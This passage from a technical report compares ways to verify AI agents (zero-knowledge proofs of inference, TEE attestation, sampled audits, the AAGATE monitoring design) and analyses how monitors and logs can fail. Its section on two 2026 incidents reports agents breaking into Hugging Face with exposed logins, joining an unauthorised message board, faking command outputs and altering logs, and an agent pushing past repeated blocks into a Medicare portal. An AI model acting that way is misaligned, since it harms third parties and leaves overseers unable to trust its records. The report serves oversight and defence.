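| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.02 seconds per token (vendor's figure) | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB |

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Wang's machine had 64 GB of memory, which was too little to prove a complete layer that handles 256 numbers per token, a third of the 768 that the smallest GPT-2 handles.

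*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. Attestable's figures would overturn that judgement if independently confirmed. In November, Anthropic announced FlashProve, its own system for proving inference. This matters because customers can get a proof only if the provider takes part.

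#### An order that takes 10,000 tokens

Suppose the purchasing agent uses 10,000 tokens on one order, including its instructions, the documents it reads and the text it writes. At DeepProve's rate for Gemma 3, the proof would take

10,000 / 86 ≈ 116 minutes

The day's 120 orders would need about 233 hours of proving, or ten machines working around the clock. Gailly and colleagues also report up to 1,855 tokens a minute when several machines share the work, which would reduce the wait to 5.4 minutes per order but requires more hardware. At Attestable's rate, one H100 would need

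10,000 / 53 ≈ 189 seconds

per order, or 6.3 hours a day. If the chip rents for €3 an hour, that is about 16 cents per order.

These estimates assume that proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but it probably grows faster because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. They also assume a model no larger than the one tested. If the agent's model were ten times as large as Gemma 4, the cost might rise to €1.60 or more.

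Finally, they assume that the provider proves each token only once. An agent typically resends its whole history to the model after every tool call. With ten calls and a history that grows by 1,000 tokens each time, proving each call separately would cover 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens and cost at least 5.5 times as much as proving the final 10,000 tokens once.

### Proving a whole agent run

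zkAgent avoids this repetition. In a language model, each token depends only on the ones before it, so a single pass over the finished transcript recomputes the model's prediction at every position. The provider can therefore prove the entire run at once, including the step that selects each token. For one run by a coding assistant, this took 99.74 seconds, and the verifier needed 0.28 seconds.

The transcript also contains replies from tools, which a dishonest provider could invent to steer the agent, so zkAgent requires evidence for each reply. If a reply came from a website, a method called zkTLS proves that it arrived over an encrypted connection to that site. If the provider ran the tool itself, a zkVM proves that the program ran correctly.

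*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes one proof per conversation turn. Each proof confirms the previous one, so the last covers the operator's identity check, the agent's starting configuration and every turn since. The zkVM proves the execution of the program that reads the model's reply and calls the tools. If the reply comes from a rented model, zkTLS shows which provider's server sent it but not which weights computed it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that no existing proof method is enough on its own for agents that rent their models, and recommends succinct proofs mainly for local tools and small models.

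### Rounding and random choices

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer. AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from one request to the next.

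Most zkML systems convert the weights to whole numbers, a form of quantisation (storing numbers with less precision). At a scale of 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95, which stands for about 0.3711. Liang and colleagues generate their proofs from an integer copy of the weights, and Attestable converts the matrix products to 8-bit integers. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenLLM* that imitating ordinary decimals in a circuit takes memory and computing time and can reduce precision.

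Wang's lookup tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. Even when the average effect is this small, rounding can change close decisions. If the original model gives supplier 12 a score of 0.3501 and supplier 17 a score of 0.3499, a small rounding error can send the order to supplier 17 instead, and everything the agent writes afterwards may differ. The cleanest solution is to serve the same integer version that the proof covers, and to run the approval tests on that version too.

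Models also choose many tokens at random. Suppose model-B gives supplier 12 a probability of 60% and supplier 17 a probability of 40%. A proof of these probabilities doesn't show that the choice between them was fair. A provider that favoured supplier 17 could draw up to five times and keep the first answer it liked, which would succeed with probability

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

To prevent this, the provider can commit to a secret number before it sees the request, combine it with a random number from the customer, and prove that the result determined every choice. Alternatively, the agent could always take the most likely token, which removes the randomness but makes choices between almost equally likely tokens more sensitive to rounding.

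### Three alternatives

The company can also get evidence about the model by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), having someone regenerate a sample of the answers, or arranging a confidential inspection.

| Method | What the company must trust | What the checker learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkML | The cryptography and the circuit | The answer and a commitment to the weights | Minutes to hours per order, or seconds to minutes if vendor figures hold |
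| TEE | The chip maker, the chip and the attested software | Hashes of the software and weights | Under 1% extra delay in one test, plus suitable hardware |
| Repeating a sample | Whoever repeats the answers | Prompts, answers and usually the weights | 1.7% more computing for 60 of 3,600 orders |
| Inspection | The auditor's skill and honesty | Whatever the provider agrees to show | Mainly staff time |

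#### Attestation from a TEE

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that runs a model inside a TEE on an H100. The customer's software and the TEE set up a shared encryption key, and the TEE proves that it is a genuine H100 in its protected mode. The prompt stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE. With a model of about 32 billion parameters and inputs of roughly 8,000 tokens, the protection added just under 1% to the response time. Nobody has audited the code, which Hazy Research released only for measuring speed.

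To identify the model as well, the software inside the TEE has to hash the weights when it loads them and include the hash in the signed evidence. It should also sign each answer with a key that never leaves the TEE. Otherwise, the provider could show evidence from one machine and answer from another.

The company must also know what software the hash stands for. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that attestation of secret code shows that the code ran as written, but not that it is trustworthy. One proposed remedy is for a language model inside the TEE to read the code and report any vulnerabilities or backdoors. The company must then trust the language model, which may miss some of them.

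Security researchers have extracted secrets from several TEE designs by measuring timing or power use, or by exploiting errors in the chip's built-in software. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key may be able to produce false evidence. Physical attacks are a particular concern because the provider under suspicion often has the chip in its own building. noze notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection. The company checking the evidence should also reject any from chips with outdated software, since a fix helps only if the provider has installed it.

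#### Repeating a sample of answers

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run some of the requests again. If the provider uses a cheaper model for a share *q* of the orders, the chance that *n* randomly chosen checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and n = 60, the chance of detecting a substitution is about 95%. If the provider substituted the model for only one of the month's 3,600 orders, the chance would fall to 1.7%. The method can therefore detect routine cost-cutting, but an auditor investigating one suspicious order would have to select it deliberately. The provider must hand over its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

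Because of rounding, the repeated answer may not match the recorded one word for word. The auditor can instead run the recorded answer through the approved model and check whether its tokens were likely choices. If the auditor tolerates too much variation, a slightly compressed version of the model could pass.

Sampling can also work within one answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a random selection, together with the weights involved. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on Llama-2-7B. The evidence is larger, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights. A provider that altered only a small part of the calculation would also be more likely to escape detection.

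When a model's weights are public, verification doesn't have to keep them secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a way for a customer to split the work between two servers and check the result with information that the model's owner publishes. Neither server learns the request as long as the two don't collude. The customer needs 179 MB of storage to use Llama 2-70B this way, compared with 140 GB to run it locally.

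#### Inspection under confidentiality

An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can compare the weights on the provider's servers with the approved hash and read the records of model changes. They can also ask about matters that no proof circuit covers, such as why some requests went to another server. But the inspection covers only the servers and dates the auditor examines, and the provider could change the model the next day.

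Ordinary usage logs show that somebody called a model, but not which weights produced the answer. For example, Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models, can record each request and answer, although noze points out that this setting is off by default.

For a purchasing agent with a limit of €500 per order, TEE attestation seems the best choice if the provider offers it, because it covers every answer with little overhead. If the model is public, repeated sampling is a good substitute. zkML makes more sense when a wrong answer would be very expensive and the parties can't agree on a chip maker or auditor to trust.

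### Proofs about tests and training data

The insurer may also want proof that model-B passed its tests. In 2024, South and other researchers demonstrated an early way to provide it. The provider runs the hidden model on a test, publishes the score with a zero-knowledge proof, and later proves that its answers come from the same weights. The second proof is needed because a good score for one set of weights doesn't show which weights the purchasing agent is using today.

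ZkAudit, also from 2024, extended the idea to training data. The provider commits to its data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and can then answer an auditor's questions about either. Its demonstrations used image classifiers and recommendation systems, not large language models.

Proving the training itself still takes a great deal of computing time. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes of proving for each training step of VGG-11, an image model. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, recent analyses of AI governance describe such proofs as promising but still impractical for the largest models.

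zkLLMPoT therefore proves the result of training and leaves out the process. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as prediction error or the difference in performance between two groups of people. The provider commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test questions. This order keeps the provider from adjusting the model to those questions. The provider then proves the model's score, and the auditor checks that it falls within an agreed range. The same method can test whether a model refuses harmful requests or has memorised a particular text.

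Other teams have worked on narrower parts of the problem. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that a provider trained a model on authorised datasets, such as approved medical records, without exposing the records. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues run safety tests inside a TEE, so the provider can hide its model from the auditor and the auditor can hide the test questions from the provider.

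A proven score's usefulness depends on what the test covered. If model-B's test contained no supplier documents with hidden instructions, a perfect score wouldn't show how the purchasing agent handles them.

### The approved model can still make a bad order

A proof that model-B ran would also verify for the toner order based on planted stock figures, because the model processed those figures correctly. zkTLS can confirm that a price list came from the supplier's website, but not that the list is free of hidden instructions. A model may also have a flaw that its tests didn't reveal, and the proof shows only that the provider ran that model.

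The proof should at least include a hash of the complete prompt, so that the company can check the input against its approved instructions and the documents in its records. The log should also link the model's answer to the order, because the program around the model could change the amount before sending the order to the supplier.

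## Combining identity, profiling and proofs

To connect a model's answer with the order that reached the supplier, the company needs its credentials, logs and proofs to refer to the same agent. AAGATE, a design from October 2025, connects all three for every agent a company runs. Huang and colleagues designed it for Kubernetes and published an open-source prototype.

### How AAGATE works

For the purchasing agent, AAGATE would work in five steps:

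1. When the agent starts, it sends a name service its DID, its public key and a list of what it can do. The name service issues a verifiable credential and a SPIFFE certificate, which tie the running container to the DID. The company can also copy the registration to a public blockchain.
2. The network blocks all outgoing traffic except the gateway's, so the agent has to hand its order to the gateway. The gateway checks the order against lists of permitted actions and rate limits, and obtains a narrow credential for that one action. It then places the order and logs the request and reply with a hash.
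3. One program checks the gateway's events against written rules. Another compares them with the agent's profile, using Isolation Forest and Markov chains. If the agent is high-risk, a second AI model in a separate container also reviews its actions.
4. A control program scores each incident and decides whether to track it, alert somebody or cut the agent off from the network.
5. Every hour, a proving service hashes the logs and posts a Groth16 proof to a public ledger. The proof shows that incidents stayed within a budget for the agent's risk tier.

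The fourth step combines two scores out of ten, one for general severity and one for risks specific to agents. In one example, a high-risk agent misuses a tool. The scores of 9.4 and 8.5 combine to 8.7, and AAGATE isolates the agent and revokes its tokens. In another, a problem in the software's supply chain scores 9.3 for severity but only 1.0 for agent-specific risk. The combined score is 5.0, so AAGATE just tracks the problem, patches it and notifies the owner, which seems lenient given the severity.

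The paper shows screenshots of the prototype but reports no detection rates, false-alarm rates or proving times. It also doesn't define the circuit or what counts as an incident. AAGATE is therefore useful as a plan for fitting the parts together, but not as evidence that they work. Its best feature is the gateway, which gives the rules, the profile and the proofs a common record under one name for each agent. The gateway is also the most attractive target, because an intruder who controlled it could act as any agent and write the log.

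### How one error leads to another

In a combined system, a mistake in one part can spoil the results of the others. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 500 stock queries a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. One day it makes 580, which gives a score of

(580 − 500) / 20 = 4

Now suppose a developer runs a reporting agent under the same identity, and it makes 300 queries a day with a standard deviation of 75. If the two agents vary independently, their shared profile has a standard deviation of

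√(20² + 75²) ≈ 78

The same 80 extra queries now score only about 1.0, and nobody gets an alarm.

With AAGATE, the error would also affect the proof. Say the budget allows two incidents an hour, and the purchasing agent places eight bad orders in one hour. If a sharp profile flags seven of them, the company can't produce a valid proof, but if a blurred profile flags only two, the proof verifies. A company could therefore pass more easily by making its monitoring less sensitive. An insurer that accepts such proofs should also ask how many seeded incidents the profile caught.

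An incomplete log is just as misleading. Suppose it contains 120 orders worth €19,500, but two more orders of €480 and €450 went straight to suppliers without being logged. The agent has spent €20,430 and broken its €20,000 daily limit, yet a proof about the log correctly gives a total below the limit. The behavioural profile is based on the same log, so it probably won't raise an alarm either. Because both results depend on that log, neither independently confirms the other.

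### Six failures and three measures

The table shows what each measure can do about six failures, assuming that the company has set the measures up properly and that the proofs cover both the purchasing rules and the model.

| Failure | Credentials | Behaviour profile | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Short lifetimes limit the damage, but the thief's signatures are valid | Catches a thief who behaves unusually | No help if the thief keeps to the rules |
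| Planted instructions | No help, because the right agent acts | Catches some unusual orders | Catch only orders that break a rule |
| Unregistered agent | Keep it out of systems that check the register, unless it uses a person's login | Has no history of the agent | No help, because its actions aren't in the log |
| Swapped model | Help only if attestation covers the model | May notice changed habits | A model proof catches it, a policy proof doesn't |
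| Altered log | Signatures expose changes by anyone without the key | May learn from the false records | Expose changes made after the company published the root |
| Harmful but permitted action | No help | Catches it only if it is unusual | No help |

Planted instructions and harmful but permitted actions are the hardest to catch. The company depends on an imperfect behavioural profile to detect them, and on limits low enough that it could tolerate a missed incident.

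### Two incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI also let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised and found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

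A month earlier, another OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data and no patients' medical histories. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament.

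| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 11–13 July | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia |
| Discovery | 13–16 July by Hugging Face, 19 July by OpenAI | 11 August by OpenAI |
| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 20 July | 11 August by OpenAI; the Australian agency read OpenAI's email on 11 September |

Nobody has rerun either incident with different protection, so what any measure would have changed is an inference.

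#### Hugging Face

The agents used Hugging Face users' working logins, which were exposed on the internet. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed accounts at four other services. This matches the stolen-key row, since each service would have mistaken the agents for its own customers. Tokens that require proof of holding a key would probably have made the copied logins useless. But the agents also exploited software flaws, which a login check doesn't cover.

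Anomaly detection did work at Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's software flagged the attack by connecting several security signals, and staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. But on 16 July they still didn't know which model was behind the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Giving each agent its own certificate would not have identified the agents to Hugging Face, because an agent that uses somebody else's login doesn't present its own certificate.

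Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. One team had noticed forbidden internet access weeks before, but the leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know how significant it was. A behaviour profile would have added more warnings, but they might have changed little unless somebody had the job of connecting them and the authority to stop the tests.

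A profile might also have learned to treat the misbehaviour as normal. OpenAI found in its later review that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run, so a baseline from that run would have included some of it as normal behaviour. Comparing each agent with its peers would also have worked poorly, because more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack.

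In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, the investigators also found that agents had faked the output of some commands, always on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the report that agents changed some logs they could reach, but that the team saw no successful change to the original records. This supports NIST's principle that the record should be beyond the agent's control. A hash chain would not have exposed the faked outputs, because they were already false when the software recorded them. A recorder outside the agents' machines might have logged the real commands, if the agents couldn't tamper with it.

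OpenAI also reports that agents didn't always distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. This resembles the row on planted instructions, except that here the instructions came from other agents. Signatures would have shown which agent wrote each message, but not whether the others should obey it.

A zero-knowledge proof would have added little, because OpenAI could have checked its own logs with an ordinary program.

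#### The Medicare portal

The agent entered the Medicare portal without an account or password, so Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had no credential to check. The agency could have identified whose agent was visiting if OpenAI had signed the agent's web requests in the way Meunier and Major propose, and if somebody at the agency had noticed the visit. Jose and Thomas report that the government was also investigating why its own systems had failed to detect the breach.

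OpenAI had the necessary records all along, but it found the access only 54 days later, in a review of billions of test and training runs. The Australian prime minister said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, so a profile that counted refused requests might have flagged the agent much sooner.

One later case suggests that faster detection is possible. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports testimony by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, that the company now monitors tests in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of a single case.

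OpenAI took 30 days to report the Medicare access after discovering it, and its email then went unread for a day and a half. None of the three measures would have shortened those delays. A legal deadline for reporting and an inbox monitored around the clock might have.

### What the law and auditors accept

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Providers and the organisations that use such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require hash chains, signatures or published roots.

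Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Buying office supplies isn't a listed use, so the purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants is.

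Huang and colleagues present AAGATE's ledger entries as support for the Act's logging duties. The entries could help show that nobody had changed the logs, but the company would still have to keep the logs, because authorities can ask providers of high-risk systems for access to them and a hash or proof doesn't contain the logged events.

The law is less clear about who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026, and that the AI Act doesn't assign responsibility in such cases. The company should therefore agree on liability in its contracts with suppliers and insurers, and keep the records needed to enforce those contracts.

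*Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Australian government will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. According to Infobae, the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and didn't define when a model counts as out of control.

EU law gives some cryptographic evidence a defined legal status. Courts may not reject an electronic document merely because it is electronic. They must also presume that a timestamp from an officially approved provider is accurate, unless someone shows otherwise. The company could have such a provider timestamp the log's root each day at little cost.

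Zero-knowledge proofs have a weaker position. The 2024 revision of eIDAS encourages EU countries to use them in digital identity wallets, but this does not establish that a regulator would accept one as evidence that a company's agent obeyed its rules. It is still unclear whether any authority would accept one in place of the records.

Auditing poses a practical problem too, because auditors commonly check a sample of entries against invoices and bank statements, and a zero-knowledge proof hides those entries. The company can offer a proof as additional evidence, but it should keep the original records.

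A private insurer is free to accept proofs by contract. The contract should specify the circuit and who has audited it, how the company shows that its log is complete, and when the insurer may demand to see the orders.

### An order of adoption

A small organisation with one or two agents can do most of what it needs without special software:

1. Give each agent its own account, and set its limits in the ordering system. The limits come first because they cap the loss even if nobody notices the problem.
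2. Replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials from the platform that runs the agent, and practise switching the agent off. This reduces the damage from a leaked key and shows whether revocation works.
3. Store the log where the agent can't change it, and compare it with invoices every month to catch orders that bypassed it.
4. Set a few fixed alarms, such as a first order from a new supplier, a refused order or more than 30 orders in an hour. They need no training data, and a small team can understand and review them.

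It can leave out the trained profile and the zero-knowledge proofs. If its insurer wants evidence, showing the orders under a confidentiality agreement is much cheaper than building a circuit.

A large organisation should start with a register of its agents, because it can't limit or monitor those it doesn't know about. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis in which non-human identities outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 144,000 non-human identities, too many to deal with at once, so it should begin with agents that can spend money, change permissions or read confidential data. Each of these agents needs an owner, its own identity and short-lived credentials.

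The next step is to add a gateway with fixed limits and a tested way to revoke an agent and all its sub-agents. The gateway should come before the profiles because it can block a forbidden order at once and produces the records used to train them. The company can then make the log tamper-evident and compare it with outside records, to avoid training a profile on a log with missing or false entries.

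Behavioural profiles come next, and at first they should only alert people. Before switching them on, the company should decide who reviews the alarms and who may stop an agent at night or at the weekend. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes, any day of the week. The company can later suspend agents automatically for the types of alarm that prove reliable in a trial.

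The company can put off verifiable credentials until its agents deal with many firms it doesn't know. If it rents its models, it can ask the provider for TEE attestation when they next negotiate.

Most companies should adopt zero-knowledge proofs of compliance last, because the proofs are expensive to develop, depend on a complete log and may not satisfy a regulator. A company that has to convince an outsider without showing its orders has reason to adopt them sooner. It can do so even before it builds profiles, because a proof that an agent kept to its daily limits needs a reliable log but no training period. The company could begin with one agent and one daily proof, and have an independent auditor compare the first month's proofs with the actual orders and the suppliers' invoices.
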